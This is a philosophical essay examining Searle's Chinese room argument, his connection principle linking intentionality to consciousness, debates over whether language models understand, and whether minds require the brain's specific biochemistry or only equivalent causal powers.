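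The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly wrote in 1997 that Searle was only exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use outside certain stereotypical conditions, and that nothing scientific was at stake. This seems to dismiss the dispute too quickly. Even if we agreed to use "understand" for competence alone, it would still be an open question whether the room has states about hamburgers, or whether anything in it is aware of what the conversation is about.

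Simon returned to the subject in 2002 with Stuart Eisenstadt in "A Chinese Room that Understands", which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises. They concede that Searle refuted the claim that any program that passes the Turing test *must* understand. But they argue that a computer can be programmed to convincingly meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and say that nobody can settle this without a definition that provides a test.

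Simon and Eisenstadt's own definition of understanding relies on a distinction between a word's extension, which is everything the word applies to, and its intension, which is roughly what determines whether it applies to a given thing. The extension of "hamburger" is all hamburgers. Someone who has the intension can look at a new object, such as a patty in a bun, and tell that it is a hamburger. Simon and Eisenstadt discuss three actual programs and argue that computers learn intensions by associating words with things they detect through sensors. Because we can inspect a program and see how it does this, they think it is easier to show that a machine understands than that a person does.

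On this definition, the man in the room doesn't understand 汉堡 ("hamburger"), because he can't tell which things it applies to. A robot that reliably picked out hamburgers would have much of what it takes to understand the word. But inspecting the robot's program shows only that it has the kind of competence the definition requires. Searle thinks a robot could have this competence and still have no states about anything, so he would reject the definition.

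Roger Schank, whose programs prompted the argument, came to hold something like Searle's view of computers. By 2015 he was saying that no computer could "understand when you tell it something", and that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson didn't know what it was saying.

### Searle's turn to consciousness

In 2010 Searle summed up the Chinese room as showing that implementing a program isn't by itself sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the original argument doesn't directly support this summary. Searle's 1980 definition of intentionality doesn't mention consciousness. It covers beliefs and desires, but not anxiety about nothing in particular.

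Searle's shift to consciousness was less sudden than it looks. He already insisted on "the first-person point of view" in his 1980 replies to the commentators. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he openly equates intrinsic intentionality (his name for original intentionality) with conscious intentionality, and in 1992 he wrote that the mind consists of subjective experiences "right down to the ground". David Chalmers concluded from Searle's later writings that consciousness had been the real issue all along.

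Searle claims that every intentional state must be at least potentially conscious, which he calls the connection principle. He can't require that every such state actually be conscious, because people still have beliefs while they are asleep.

Searle's argument for it starts from the fact that people always think of things in some ways and not others. He calls this feature of a mental state its aspectual shape. His example is a man who wants water but doesn't want H2O, because he has never thought of water in that way. When the man reaches for a glass of water, he is also reaching for H2O, so his behaviour doesn't reveal which he has in mind.

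The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every intentional state presents its object under some aspects and not others.
2. Facts about a person's behaviour, or about her neurons described simply as neurons, don't determine which aspects these are.
3. While the waitress sleeps without dreaming, nothing is happening in her brain except the activity of neurons.
4. She still has beliefs, and the beliefs still have their aspects.
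5. This makes sense only if having the beliefs consists in having neurons that can cause conscious thoughts with those aspects.
6. So an unconscious state is intentional only if it is the sort of thing that could be conscious.

Searle compares an unconscious belief to a bottle of poison on a shelf, which is poisonous because of what it could do, even though it isn't poisoning anyone. David Smith (1999), in *John Searle*, says that on this view unconscious states are only "derivatively mental".

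The principle excludes the fatty sheaths around nerve fibres from the mind, because they couldn't become thoughts, even though they help us think. It also excludes the rules of grammar that, according to many linguists, children follow but can't become aware of. Searle thinks there are no such unconscious rules in the mind, only neurons that work in a certain way.

If the principle is true, a computer that could never be conscious has no states about hamburgers, however good its Chinese is. But to use this against strong AI, Searle has to show that running a program can't produce consciousness. The man's report doesn't show that, because it covers only his own mind.

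### Testing the connection principle

The fifth step is the hardest to accept. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that a state's potential to become conscious doesn't preserve its aspectual shape as actual consciousness does. If the sleeping waitress's neurons can't now represent hamburgers under one aspect rather than another, it is hard to see how the thoughts they might cause tomorrow could change this.

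Searle would answer that a sleeping person's belief is just this capacity to cause conscious thoughts. But her neurons also have the capacity to make her send the hamburger back if she learnt where it had been, and to let her infer that the kitchen was dirty. A functionalist would say that capacities like these fix the aspect. Searle replies that they don't, because even someone who says yes to water and no to H2O may mean something unusual by the words. According to *Consciousness and the first person* (2007), his argument assumes that only conscious states have an aspectual shape in their own right, an assumption that rests on a "Cartesian" view that subjectivity implies consciousness. The case of the sleeping waitress gives people who don't already hold that view little reason to adopt it.

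Searle himself considers a possible counterexample. Suppose everyone who wants water has a certain pattern in their brain, and some people have the pattern and look for water but can never become conscious of wanting any. He answers that the pattern is still capable of causing a conscious desire, as it does in everyone else, and that something in these people must be blocking it. This answer protects the principle but makes it very hard to test, since someone can always say that an unconscious state would have become conscious if nothing had blocked it.

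Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle hasn't found a version of the Connection Principle that is both plausible and in conflict with what cognitive scientists believe. On a weak version, a creature that could never be conscious of anything could not have intentional states. They find this plausible, but a linguist who thinks people follow unconscious rules of grammar can accept it, since those people can be conscious of other things.

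A stronger version, on which each unconscious intentional state could itself have been conscious, would conflict with cognitive science. Fodor and Lepore test it on words that are on the tip of someone's tongue. People who can't quite remember a word are much better than chance at guessing its first letter, stress pattern and number of syllables. According to a standard explanation, the brain's representation of the word is active, but not active enough to reach consciousness. Once it is active enough, it has very different effects, and the person can say the word.

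Fodor and Lepore argue that what a mental state does partly determines what kind of state it is, and that some states of one kind couldn't have been states of another. A particular doubt that it will rain, for example, couldn't have been a belief that it will. So the state of having a word on the tip of one's tongue may be one that couldn't have been conscious, even though a conscious state with the same content often follows it. Similarly, they say, a shout and a whisper may carry the same message, but a particular shout could never have been a whisper.

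They admit that this objection is technical and that they don't know whether the example works. The objection also does little to defend strong AI. Searle needs only the weak version of the principle to argue against strong AI, because that version excludes a computer that was never conscious of anything, and they find that version plausible.

Their other complaint is more serious for him. They say that Searle's only argument for the connection is that he can't think of anything else that would separate original intentionality from the fake kind, and that he doesn't explain why it should be consciousness rather than relative humidity or the time of day. This is a little unfair, because he also has the argument from aspects, and conscious thoughts do present things under aspects. But that is a reason to think that consciousness is *enough* for aspectual shape, and he needs to show that nothing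 else is enough.

### Meaning and awareness of meaning

Dennett thinks Searle conflates the claim that syntax can't produce semantics with the claim that syntax can't produce *consciousness* of semantics. The man in the room can give good evidence for the second claim, since he can tell us what he is aware of. But according to Dennett, Searle never considers that something might have meaningful states without being conscious of their meaning.

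In the 1980 paper, Searle denies that he is talking about awareness of meaning. He says that when a computer prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2", its symbols have no interpretation at all for the computer, not that it lacks further information about how to interpret them. So he doesn't confuse the two claims there. Dennett's point about the evidence still seems right, though, because the man in the room can testify only that he isn't aware of any meaning.

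Something can be about a thing even when nobody is aware that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is of Turing even if everyone takes it for somebody else. But a photograph doesn't understand anything, so if unconscious states can amount to understanding, they must do more than represent something. Presumably they must also guide what the system infers and does.

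Dennett goes much further and says that intrinsic intentionality doesn't exist, in people or anywhere else, and that a suitable program running on a fast enough machine has the only kind of intentionality there is. People who find this unbelievable can still accept his criticism if they hold that some states have original intentionality but don't get it from consciousness.

Hauser made a related objection in 2002. Searle concludes that he understands no Chinese because it seems quite obvious to him that he doesn't. Hauser compares this with Descartes, who could clearly imagine himself existing without his body and wrongly inferred that he could exist without it. Someone who understands Chinese normally knows that she does, but perhaps not always.

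Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they can't see a light, but when asked to guess where it is, they point to it far more often than chance would predict. Their guesses are evidence that they have information about the light without being aware of it. It is hard to find similar evidence for Searle's man. If we showed him 汉堡 and asked him to guess which of four pictures it went with, nothing in the story suggests that he would be right more than one time in four. Hauser is right that the man's denial doesn't prove that he understands nothing, but there are other reasons to believe him.

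The philosopher Terry Horgan defends the link between understanding and experience. In 2013 he wrote that the real moral of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires states with "intrinsic phenomenal character", meaning there is something it is like to be in them. On his view, this character is itself directed at things.

The room offers Searle some support. For the man inside, reading a question in English is a completely different experience from reading one in Chinese. We naturally describe the difference by saying that he understands only the English question, and someone who had never experienced such a difference might not know what Searle was talking about.

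However, we say that toddlers and dogs understand a few words, and it isn't clear that this is a claim about their experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a hypothetical person who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" but has the conscious experience of understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" She still answers "12", because the rest of her mind works normally. If this happened all the time and nobody could ever tell, we might well say that she understood the questions and had odd experiences while answering them. Horgan would presumably have to say that she misunderstood every question.

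Philosophers also discuss zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. If understanding requires experience, zombies don't understand English, though their friends could not tell them from people who do, and natural selection could not favour one over the other. The encyclopedia suggests that there may therefore be no real difference between them. But the same behaviour can be produced in different ways. Even if a zombie could order a hamburger without any experiences, a real customer may order one because of how he consciously thinks of it. So experience may play a part in human understanding even if zombies are possible. If Horgan is right, though, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether someone understands.

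### Language models

In 2001 Robert Damper wrote that a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese was science fiction. Since late 2022, chatbots based on large language models have become familiar, and they can converse fluently at length. Their fluency makes Searle's thought experiment less fanciful, but it can't refute him, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect.

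A chatbot's statements about whether it understands are weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that in 2024 ChatGPT wrote that it understood English words, and explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". Minutes later it wrote that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. We believe the man in the room when he says that he doesn't understand Chinese because we already know that he is a conscious person who can report on himself. A chatbot's statements about itself are more of the output that Searle told us to disregard, and it learnt to produce them from text written by people, some of whom had presumably read Searle.

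The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder suggested in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they say the way people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions but without a deep grasp of why the equations are as they are. Her claim is about degrees of competence, so it conflicts with Searle's "zero" only if competence counts as understanding.

What goes on inside the model could tell us more. Sloman, who rejects most of what Searle says, agrees with him that behaviour isn't enough and that it matters how a system produces it. Sloman imagines a huge table in which an extraordinarily farsighted programmer has written an answer to every question the examiners will ask. The table would pass the test and then fail on the first question the programmer hadn't foreseen. So even competence, if it means being able to cope with new situations, depends on the mechanism that produces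 the answers.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, can look for such a mechanism. Suppose they give a model thousands of restaurant stories that never say outright whether the customer ate, and record the model's internal states. They look for a pattern that is present only when the customer ate, and check that it also works for stories about soup. Then they artificially switch the pattern on partway through the story about the burnt hamburger. If the model now answers that the man ate the hamburger, and also that he probably left a tip, the pattern does much of what the belief that he ate does in a human reader.

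This result would be good evidence that the model wasn't just looking up answers. It would also bear on intentionality, though how much depends on one's theory. People who think a state gets its content from its connections with other states in the same system would be impressed by the link between eating and tipping. Those who think content requires a causal connection with the world would ask how the pattern is connected with hamburgers. The connection runs through the people who ate them and wrote about them, but people also learn many words from others without ever seeing what the words stand for.

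The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a system's states get genuine content from their history, through natural selection or learning. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't add, and he compared the states of most machines to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but comes from the wrong place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his account would apparently allow artificial systems to have intentionality if they got the right history by learning. Schank's team wrote their program's script by hand, while a language model acquires its internal states by training on text, though it is debatable whether this is learning of the right kind.

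The experiment wouldn't show whether the model consciously understood anything. Researchers would need a theory of which physical states are conscious to determine that, and on some biological theories no ordinary computer could have conscious states. If the connection principle is true, researchers without such a theory also couldn't tell whether the pattern was about a hamburger, even if it reliably tracked whether someone had eaten one.

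## What Searle means by the causal powers of the brain

Searle told his commentators in 1980 that he didn't know how brains produce understanding, and that apparently nobody else did either. "The causal powers of the brain" is his name for whatever enables them to produce it. He still holds that anything else with a mind must have powers equal to these, and Boden takes him to mean that metal and silicon are obviously unsuitable. Whether he does mean this depends largely on what "equal" means here.

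### The five propositions

Searle summarised his 1980 paper in five propositions. Slightly shortened, and with his own account of where each comes from, they are:

1. Certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. (An empirical fact.)
2. Running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. (The Chinese room is the argument for this.)
3. The brain doesn't produce intentionality by running a program. (From 1 and 2.)
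4. Any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. (A trivial consequence of 1.)
5. Nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. They would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain. (From 2 and 4.)

Searle has already denied that running a program is ever sufficient for intentionality. If the brain produced intentionality by running a program, then running that program would be sufficient, so the brain can't produce it that way. This reasoning is valid if "by running a program" means that the program produces intentionality on its own. The conclusion doesn't follow if the program is only part of what produces it, just as bakers make bread from flour even though flour by itself isn't sufficient for bread.

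Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, concluded that brains can't produce mental phenomena "solely by virtue of running a computer program". The word "solely" leaves room for programs in psychology. Hauser uses "cognitivism" for claims about what explains the mind, such as Boden's claim, which he quotes, that AI concepts of some sort must form part of psychological theory. A cognitivist can agree that a brain needs more than a program to produce mental phenomena.

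Searle's proposition about creating minds artificially contains two claims. The first, that nobody can create a mind just by designing programs, follows from the premise that no program is sufficient for a mind, without any premise about brains. The second, that the builder has to duplicate the brain's powers, depends entirely on the claim that every mechanism with intentionality has powers equal to a brain's.

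That claim doesn't look like a trivial consequence. If A is enough for B, it doesn't follow that B requires A, or even something much like A. Boiling water is enough to cook an egg, but so is a hot frying pan, and the pan needn't otherwise resemble boiling water.

### Three ways to equal a steam engine

Suppose a steam engine on a building site lifts a tonne of bricks ten metres in twenty seconds. The work comes to about 98,000 joules (1,000 × 9.8 × 10), so the engine has to deliver about 4.9 kilowatts. The owner wants to replace it with something that has "equal powers". She could mean any of three things:

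- The replacement must be a full match and do everything the steam engine does. It must lift the bricks, but it must also hiss, warm the driver's hands and leave soot on the neighbours' washing.
- The replacement must have enough power to lift the same load in the same time. An electric motor that delivers 4.9 kilowatts would do, and so would seven good horses.
- The replacement must work in the same way, by burning coal to boil water.

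Searle's claim about brains could similarly require a full match with the brain, enough power to produce a mind, or the same biochemistry.

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, assume Searle can't mean that an artificial mind must have all the causal powers of a brain. A brain has the power to smell bad when it rots, to harbour slow viruses such as kuru, and to turn yellow when stained with horseradish peroxidase. An artificial mind presumably doesn't need these powers, just as an aeroplane doesn't need to lay eggs like a bird in order to fly.

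Searle's premise is that brain processes produce intentionality in animals as well as in people, and he thinks it natural to credit dogs with mental states. But no dog's brain can learn Chinese or do long division. So if a dog's brain can produce intentionality, a mechanism can produce it without having everything that a human brain has.

The claim that a mind requires the brain's biochemistry doesn't follow from Searle's premise either. An engineer who had only seen steam engines would know that burning coal can lift bricks, but she couldn't infer that nothing else can. Similarly, the only minds we have met depend on neurons, but we can't infer that every mind must.

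If "equal powers" means enough power to produce a mind, however, the inference works:

1. Certain brain processes can produce intentionality.
2. Suppose that some other mechanism can produce it too.
3. Then this mechanism has a power that brains also have, namely the power to produce intentionality.

This claim is almost trivial, so nobody could reasonably object to it. Even someone who believed that minds come from immaterial souls and have nothing to do with brains could agree that whatever produces intentionality is able to produce it. The premise about brains adds only that brains can produce it too.

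In January 1990, Searle wrote that a mind needs causal powers "(at least) equivalent" to a brain's. He compared this to saying that an electric engine must produce at least as much power as a petrol engine to run a car as fast, and pointed out that this implies nothing about the mechanism.

Searle's conclusion is as safe as he says, but only because it excludes so little. Telling engineers that they must duplicate the brain's power to produce a mind is like telling them that a hoist must be able to hoist things. They can't learn from it whether silicon would work. Requiring a machine to match all of the brain's causal powers would exclude silicon, but only because it would exclude practically everything except brains. Of the requirements somebody might seriously propose, only the requirement of the same biochemistry rules out silicon.

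Searle said his argument was only that running a program doesn't guarantee that a machine has the right causal powers. Whether a given machine has them is, he said, an empirical question. Several commentators in 1980 thought he was using the brain's causal powers as an argument against strong AI, and he answered that they had misunderstood him.

### What Searle allows and what he rules out

Searle says that an artificial machine with neurons sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and that neurons may not be required, since other chemical processes might have the same effects. Martians, for example, might have intentionality even though their brains are made of different stuff. Searle regards this as an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise. In 1990 he added silicon chips and vacuum tubes to the candidates, and said that the issue was "up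 for grabs".

Elsewhere Searle sounds much less open-minded. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Searle dismisses these materials, along with water pipes and wind, as "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality, but he gives no experiment or theory to support this. If it is an empirical question whether the stuff Martians are made of can produce intentionality, it ought to be an empirical question for water pipes too, however unpromising they look.

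In 1990 Searle makes a similar remark about ordinary computers. His own computers give off heat and a humming noise, and he asks whether they might also give off consciousness. He answers that logic doesn't forbid it, but that "Scientifically, the idea is out of the question". Yet he had opened the same article by saying that, for all we know, we could make a thinking machine out of silicon chips. It's reasonable to guess that he thought the silicon would have to be arranged quite differently from the way it is in a desktop computer, but he doesn't say how.

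Boden therefore has some basis for accusing Searle of thinking that hardware obviously lacks the right powers. But Searle could withdraw these remarks without changing any of the five propositions in his derivation.

It is also unclear how anyone would settle the empirical question. If a Martian ordered a hamburger, found it burnt and stormed out, and surgeons found green crystals in his head after he died, how would they determine whether he had understood the menu?

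Searle credits dogs with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because we can see that they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. The Martian has only behaviour in his favour, and Searle doesn't think that is enough. The neuropsychologist John Marshall raised this problem in 1980, when he asked how Searle would know that he had built a silicon mind unless he had an abstract description of what it shared with a carbon one. Functionalists are trying to give such a description.

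Searle could answer that we should first find out how brains cause mental states. He was impressed by how specific the causes seem to be. For example, a peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. But this only tells us how people and other animals get thirsty. A steam engine also depends on specific parts, such as valves that have to open at the right moment, yet an electric motor can replace it without having any valves. To find out whether something else could replace the peptide, we would need to know which of its effects matter for thirst.

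Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that which powers are relevant is an empirical question, but they think the evidence already counts against requiring biochemistry at every level. Carver Mead and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology had built chips that worked like a retina and a cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. They based the circuits on the anatomy of the cat's retina and the barn owl's cochlea. The chips contained no neurochemicals, but they responded to real light and sound in real time, and their output was very similar to that of the real organs.

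The Churchlands acknowledge that the artificial retina didn't see anything, since it wasn't connected to anything like the rest of a brain. Mead's work is good evidence that silicon can do some of the jobs nerve tissue does. Searle could accept this and say that producing a mind is a further job, and nobody knew whether a whole brain built this way would do it.

### "Brains cause minds"

In his 1984 book, Searle shortened his premise about brains to "brains cause minds", which he admitted was rather crude. He meant that processes in the brain cause the mental processes that make up a mind. He combined this premise with his argument that programs have only a syntax, and drew much the same conclusions as in 1980.

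In the January 1990 article, "Brains cause minds" is the fourth and last axiom. Searle has already argued that programs aren't sufficient for minds, and he now adds three more conclusions:

- Any other system that can cause minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains.
- Any artificial brain would have to duplicate "the specific causal powers of brains", and it couldn't do this just by running a formal program.
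- Human brains don't produce mental phenomena solely by running a program.

The word "specific" here may lead readers to think that Searle has derived something about biology. An electric engine can have the same power output as a petrol engine without duplicating its specific powers, such as the power to ignite fuel and produce fumes. Likewise, if an artificial brain needs only equivalent powers, it doesn't need to duplicate the specific ones, unless "specific causal powers" just means the power to cause minds.

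"Brains cause minds" also doesn't imply that only brains cause minds, though it is easy to slip from the first claim to the second. Smoking causes cancer, but people who have never smoked get cancer too.

The word "trivial" provoked an exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that had published the original paper. Kenneth MacQueen, of Huntington University in Ontario, contributed a commentary, *Not a trivial consequence* (1990), and Searle responded in *The causal powers of the brain: The necessity of sufficiency* (1990). The subtitle fits the harmless version of his claim, which is that anything that produces a mind must have powers sufficient to produce one, though other powers may also be sufficient.

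Searle's general view of the mind, which he called biological naturalism, is that processes in the brain cause mental states, and that these states are higher-level features of the brain. Searle thinks it is common in nature for something to cause one of its own features in this way. For example, the behaviour of water molecules makes a glass of water liquid, and the liquidity is a feature of the water, although no single molecule is liquid.

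The comparison with liquidity suits Searle well, because liquidity is a real physical feature that nobody could produce just by writing a program. But it also shows why biological naturalism doesn't make biology indispensable, since mercury and olive oil are liquid without having the chemistry of water. Searle acknowledged the general point in a 2004 essay, where he wrote that we might build a conscious machine just as we have built artificial hearts, but that we don't yet know how to because we don't know how the brain produces consciousness.

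Searle holds that a program doesn't specify the materials it runs on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2010 he applied this point to the brain, arguing that a specification of which systems run a given program necessarily leaves out the brain's biologically specific powers to cause cognition.

This is true, but a specification can leave something out without excluding it. The description "vehicle with four wheels" doesn't mention an engine, but most vehicles with four wheels have one. If we know only that a machine "runs the program for Chinese", we can't tell whether it has the power to produce a mind.

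### Whitmer's defence

Jeffrey Whitmer thinks that we can say more about the powers than Searle did. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, accepts the Chinese room argument and constructs a positive theory from Searle's scattered remarks. His "causal argument" runs roughly as follows:

1. If something has the causal powers of a human brain, that is enough for it to have intentional states.
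2. Anything that exercises these powers in the same way as a human brain will have the same intentional states.
3. To have the same powers is to have parts that can work in the same mechanistic way as the parts of the brain, or in an analogous way.
4. The parts of the brain interact through biochemical electrical currents.
5. So something will have the same intentional states as a human brain only if its parts interact electrically in an analogous way.

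The "only if" does not follow, because the premises are about what is enough to produce intentional states and the conclusion is about what those states require. Whitmer has repeated the mistake of inferring that only boiling water cooks eggs from the fact that boiling water cooks them. He could fill the gap by adding the premise that nothing could have the same intentional states without the same powers. This would be trivial if "the same powers" just meant the power to produce those states, but Whitmer means that the parts work in a similar way, so the premise is a substantial claim that needs evidence.

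Whitmer immediately adds that his conclusion may be too conservative, since parts that interacted magnetically or optically might do just as well. This seems sensible, and it fits a remark he quotes from a 1982 review, where Searle wrote that a system with a different chemistry "would have to be able to cause what the brain causes". But once light and magnetism are allowed, the premise about electrical currents no longer plays a role in the argument. The only remaining requirement is that the parts work in an analogous way, and we need to know which similarities count.

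He tries to show this with an example. Surgeons spread out the neurons of a living brain but keep all their connections intact. Whenever a neuron is damaged, they replace it with a silicon chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, until they have replaced every neuron. Whitmer thinks Searle would accept that this could happen and that the brain would still have its intentional states, because the actual causal relations would be intact. But Searle had said only that it was an empirical question whether silicon could duplicate the electrochemical basis of intentionality in a damaged brain.

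According to Whitmer, a program that merely described the chips would have no such states. If a chip takes in three impulses of one strength and gives out two of another, a programmer can write an equation for this, but the equation doesn't stimulate anything.

That is right, but a chip could also contain a processor that ran a program to work out when to send the next two impulses. It would send real impulses to real neighbours, at the right time and strength. Whitmer says in a note that his chips are analog devices, which respond to continuously varying quantities and don't calculate with 0s and 1s. But he doesn't explain why the neighbours' activity should support a mind when the impulses come from an analog chip but not when identical impulses come from a digital one. His example distinguishes machines that cause things from descriptions that don't, and a computer running a program causes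 things just as the analog chip does.

John Haugeland tested Searle's idea with a similar case in 1980. A thin coating on a Chinese-speaking woman's neurons stops them from setting one another off. A demon who speaks only English sees which neurons would have fired and stimulates them himself. The woman goes on speaking Chinese. Haugeland argued that the demon now has the causal powers her neurons used to have, although he understands no Chinese.

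Searle replied that her neurons still have the right powers and "just need some help". If so, she can understand Chinese without the usual chemical signals between her neurons, as long as something delivers the same stimulation. He added that a simulation will reproduce the brain's effects if it is at a low enough level to reproduce the causes and not merely describe them. He doesn't say how low is low enough, and a functionalist would say the level at which neurons trigger one another is low enough.

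### What the room leaves open

Suppose the Chinese room argument succeeds, so running a program isn't sufficient for understanding. We might hope to learn from the room what else is needed.

Searle argues that there must be something about him that enables him to understand English, and something missing that prevents him from understanding Chinese. He asks why we couldn't give a machine whatever that something is. He answers that he understands English because he is an organism with a certain biological structure, which can produce understanding under certain conditions.

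The man in the room is the same organism when he looks at Chinese as when he reads English. He has a healthy human brain, with its neurons and peptides, and he is also running the program, yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. So a lack of the right biochemistry can't explain why he doesn't understand it.

A native Chinese speaker's brain is made of the same kind of stuff as the brain of the man in the room, but its neurons are presumably connected differently, because she has learnt Chinese and he hasn't. Searle can say that learning is one of his "certain conditions", and that only neurons, or something with similar powers, can support the right connections. This may be true, but the room provides no evidence for it. The man and the native speaker both have neurons, so comparing them can't show whether a mind could do without neurons.

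The room also doesn't show that a machine running the right program would lack understanding. Suppose a locksmith cuts a key of exactly the right shape out of cold butter, and it bends in the lock. This shows that the right shape isn't sufficient to open the door, but not that a brass key of the same shape would fail or that shape doesn't matter. Nor can we tell from the butter key alone whether it failed because it was soft, yellow, or not brass.

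If the man in the room runs the program without understanding Chinese, then not everything that runs it understands Chinese, but something else that runs it might still. Searle accepts this. In 1990 he said that strong AI is the claim that computers with the right programs *must* be thinking, not just that they *might* be.

The Churchlands' example of a luminous room makes a related point about appearances. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagine a critic who sits in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. The magnet moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce waves that anybody could see. The Churchlands don't think the Chinese room understands Chinese, but they say we can't learn from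 its apparent lack of understanding whether symbol manipulation could ever produce understanding.

Searle replies that electromagnetic waves have physical powers that scientists can investigate, whereas 0s and 1s have no such powers. The only power a symbol has as a symbol is to bring about the next step when the program runs. If the Churchlands mean the powers of the hardware, he says, their analogy may be sound, but it wouldn't support strong AI, because supporters of strong AI think the hardware doesn't matter.

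This reply defends Searle's argument against strong AI well, but it also shows how little the argument implies about actual computers. Every computer that runs a program has hardware with physical powers. We can't tell from the Chinese room argument whether these include the power to produce a mind, because the man in the room has different hardware.

The hardware could contribute in at least two ways. A machine's circuits might make it conscious whatever program it ran, just as they give off heat whatever program it runs. The program would then have nothing to do with its having a mind. Alternatively, the same circuits might understand Chinese when they ran one program and understand nothing when they ran WordStar. Strong AI would still be false, because other hardware could run the Chinese program without understanding, but this machine would need the program to understand Chinese.

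## Whether intentionality is a product like milk or sugar

Searle expects most hardware to contribute nothing to a mind because he regards intentionality as a biological phenomenon, as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on the specific biochemistry that gives rise to it. A computer simulation of a leaf might correctly predict how much sugar the leaf will make, but nobody expects to get sugar from the simulation, or milk from a simulation of a cow.

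Searle thinks people expect more from a simulated mind because they are still dualists. He means that, on their view, what is mental about the mind has no intrinsic connection with the physical properties of the brain, not that they believe in souls. According to strong AI, he says, a Cartesian soul or a Hegelian world spirit could run the right program as well as an electronic machine could. He was surprised by how much the idea that human minds might depend on the physics and chemistry of human brains shocked AI researchers.

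This is a rather broad use of "dualism". People have built clocks out of brass, quartz and dripping water. Someone who thinks the material matters little isn't a dualist about clocks, because she can still believe that every clock is a physical thing.

Searle's comparison with milk and sugar is partly about the difference between simulating something and producing it. He also uses it to suggest that the brain's chemistry matters, and Boden disputes this second point.

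### Boden's reply

Boden agrees that the brain's biochemistry produces intentionality. She thinks the comparison with photosynthesis is misleading because it makes this sound like something we understand. Her reply, which course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi paraphrase, runs roughly as follows:

1. We can identify what photosynthesis produces, and we can explain how chlorophyll helps to produce it.
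2. We don't agree on what intentionality is, and nobody can explain how neurons produce it.
3. As far as neuroscientists can explain how neurons support the mind, what matters is the information the neurons carry, not their chemistry as such.
4. Devices made of metal and silicon can carry some of the same information.
5. So the comparison with photosynthesis gives us no good reason to think that intentionality requires the brain's biochemistry.

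The contrast between photosynthesis and intentionality is fair. A plant turns six molecules of carbon dioxide and six of water into one molecule of glucose and six of oxygen. Chlorophyll absorbs light and passes on energetic electrons, which drive the later reactions. Anyone looking for a substitute for chlorophyll therefore knows what it has to do and can test whether sugar is produced.

Nobody can test a machine for intentionality the way they can test a liquid for sugar. Horgan thinks intentionality requires experience, Dretske thinks it requires the right history, and Dennett denies that original intentionality exists. They would disagree about whether an experiment had produced intentionality even if they agreed about everything that happened in the laboratory.

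### What an eye shares with a camera

Boden uses the rods and cones, the light-sensitive cells of the eye, to show that information matters more than chemistry. Each cell contains a pigment that changes shape when it absorbs light. This sets off chemical reactions that alter the voltage across the cell's membrane, which affects how much transmitter chemical the cell releases to its neighbours. A photodiode, the light detector in a digital camera, uses silicon instead of a pigment. Light frees electrons in the silicon, and a current flows.

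Suppose a row of three cones and a row of three photodiodes each face a bun with a burnt patch in the middle. Cones become more negative in brighter light, so their voltages might be −60, −40 and −60 millivolts. The photodiodes might give currents of 6, 2 and 6 microamps. The chemistry and the numbers differ, but the middle reading stands out in both rows, and a different reading would stand out if the patch moved. A system with suitable connections could use either row to locate the patch.

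A psychologist who wants to explain how a customer notices the patch needs this pattern, and wouldn't have to change much of the explanation if the pigment turned out to be a different molecule. Churchland and Churchland give two similar descriptions of the nervous system, neither of which mentions a particular chemical. They say that almost a million distinct signals from the retina reach their target in the brain at the same time, and that the frequency at which a neuron fires varies continuously with its inputs.

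Cochlear implants are better evidence than cameras, because their users certainly have minds. An implant does the work of damaged cells in the inner ear with a microphone, a processor and electrodes that stimulate the auditory nerve. Many people with an implant can follow a conversation, and nobody thinks they only appear to understand it.

Searle could accept all of this. Rods and cones are at the edge of the nervous system, and it may not matter what supplies the brain with signals. The brain itself may still need a particular chemistry to make sense of them, just as a person fed through a tube still needs something to digest the food.

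Neuroscientists may also explain the mind in terms of information because this is what they know how to study. They can record when a neuron fires and compare this with what an animal is looking at. If some chemical process contributed to intentionality without affecting the signals, they would miss it. Alcohol affects the mind chemically, but it also changes how readily neurons fire, so we can't tell whether the chemistry matters in itself or only because it alters the signals.

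Boden's claim about information is therefore a reasonable summary of the explanations we have, and later ones might be different.

### Information without an interpreter

Searle had already attacked the idea that brains and computers have information processing in common. In the full sense, he says, people process information when they think about an arithmetic problem or answer questions about a story, and a computer does not. In a weaker sense, he says, anything processes information if outside observers can interpret its inputs and outputs as information. Computers process information in this weaker sense, as do his stomach and hurricanes.

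If neurons carry information in the full sense, they already have intentionality, so Boden can't use that information to explain where intentionality comes from. If they carry it only in the weaker sense, as hurricanes do, it is hard to see how that information could lead to a thought about a hamburger.

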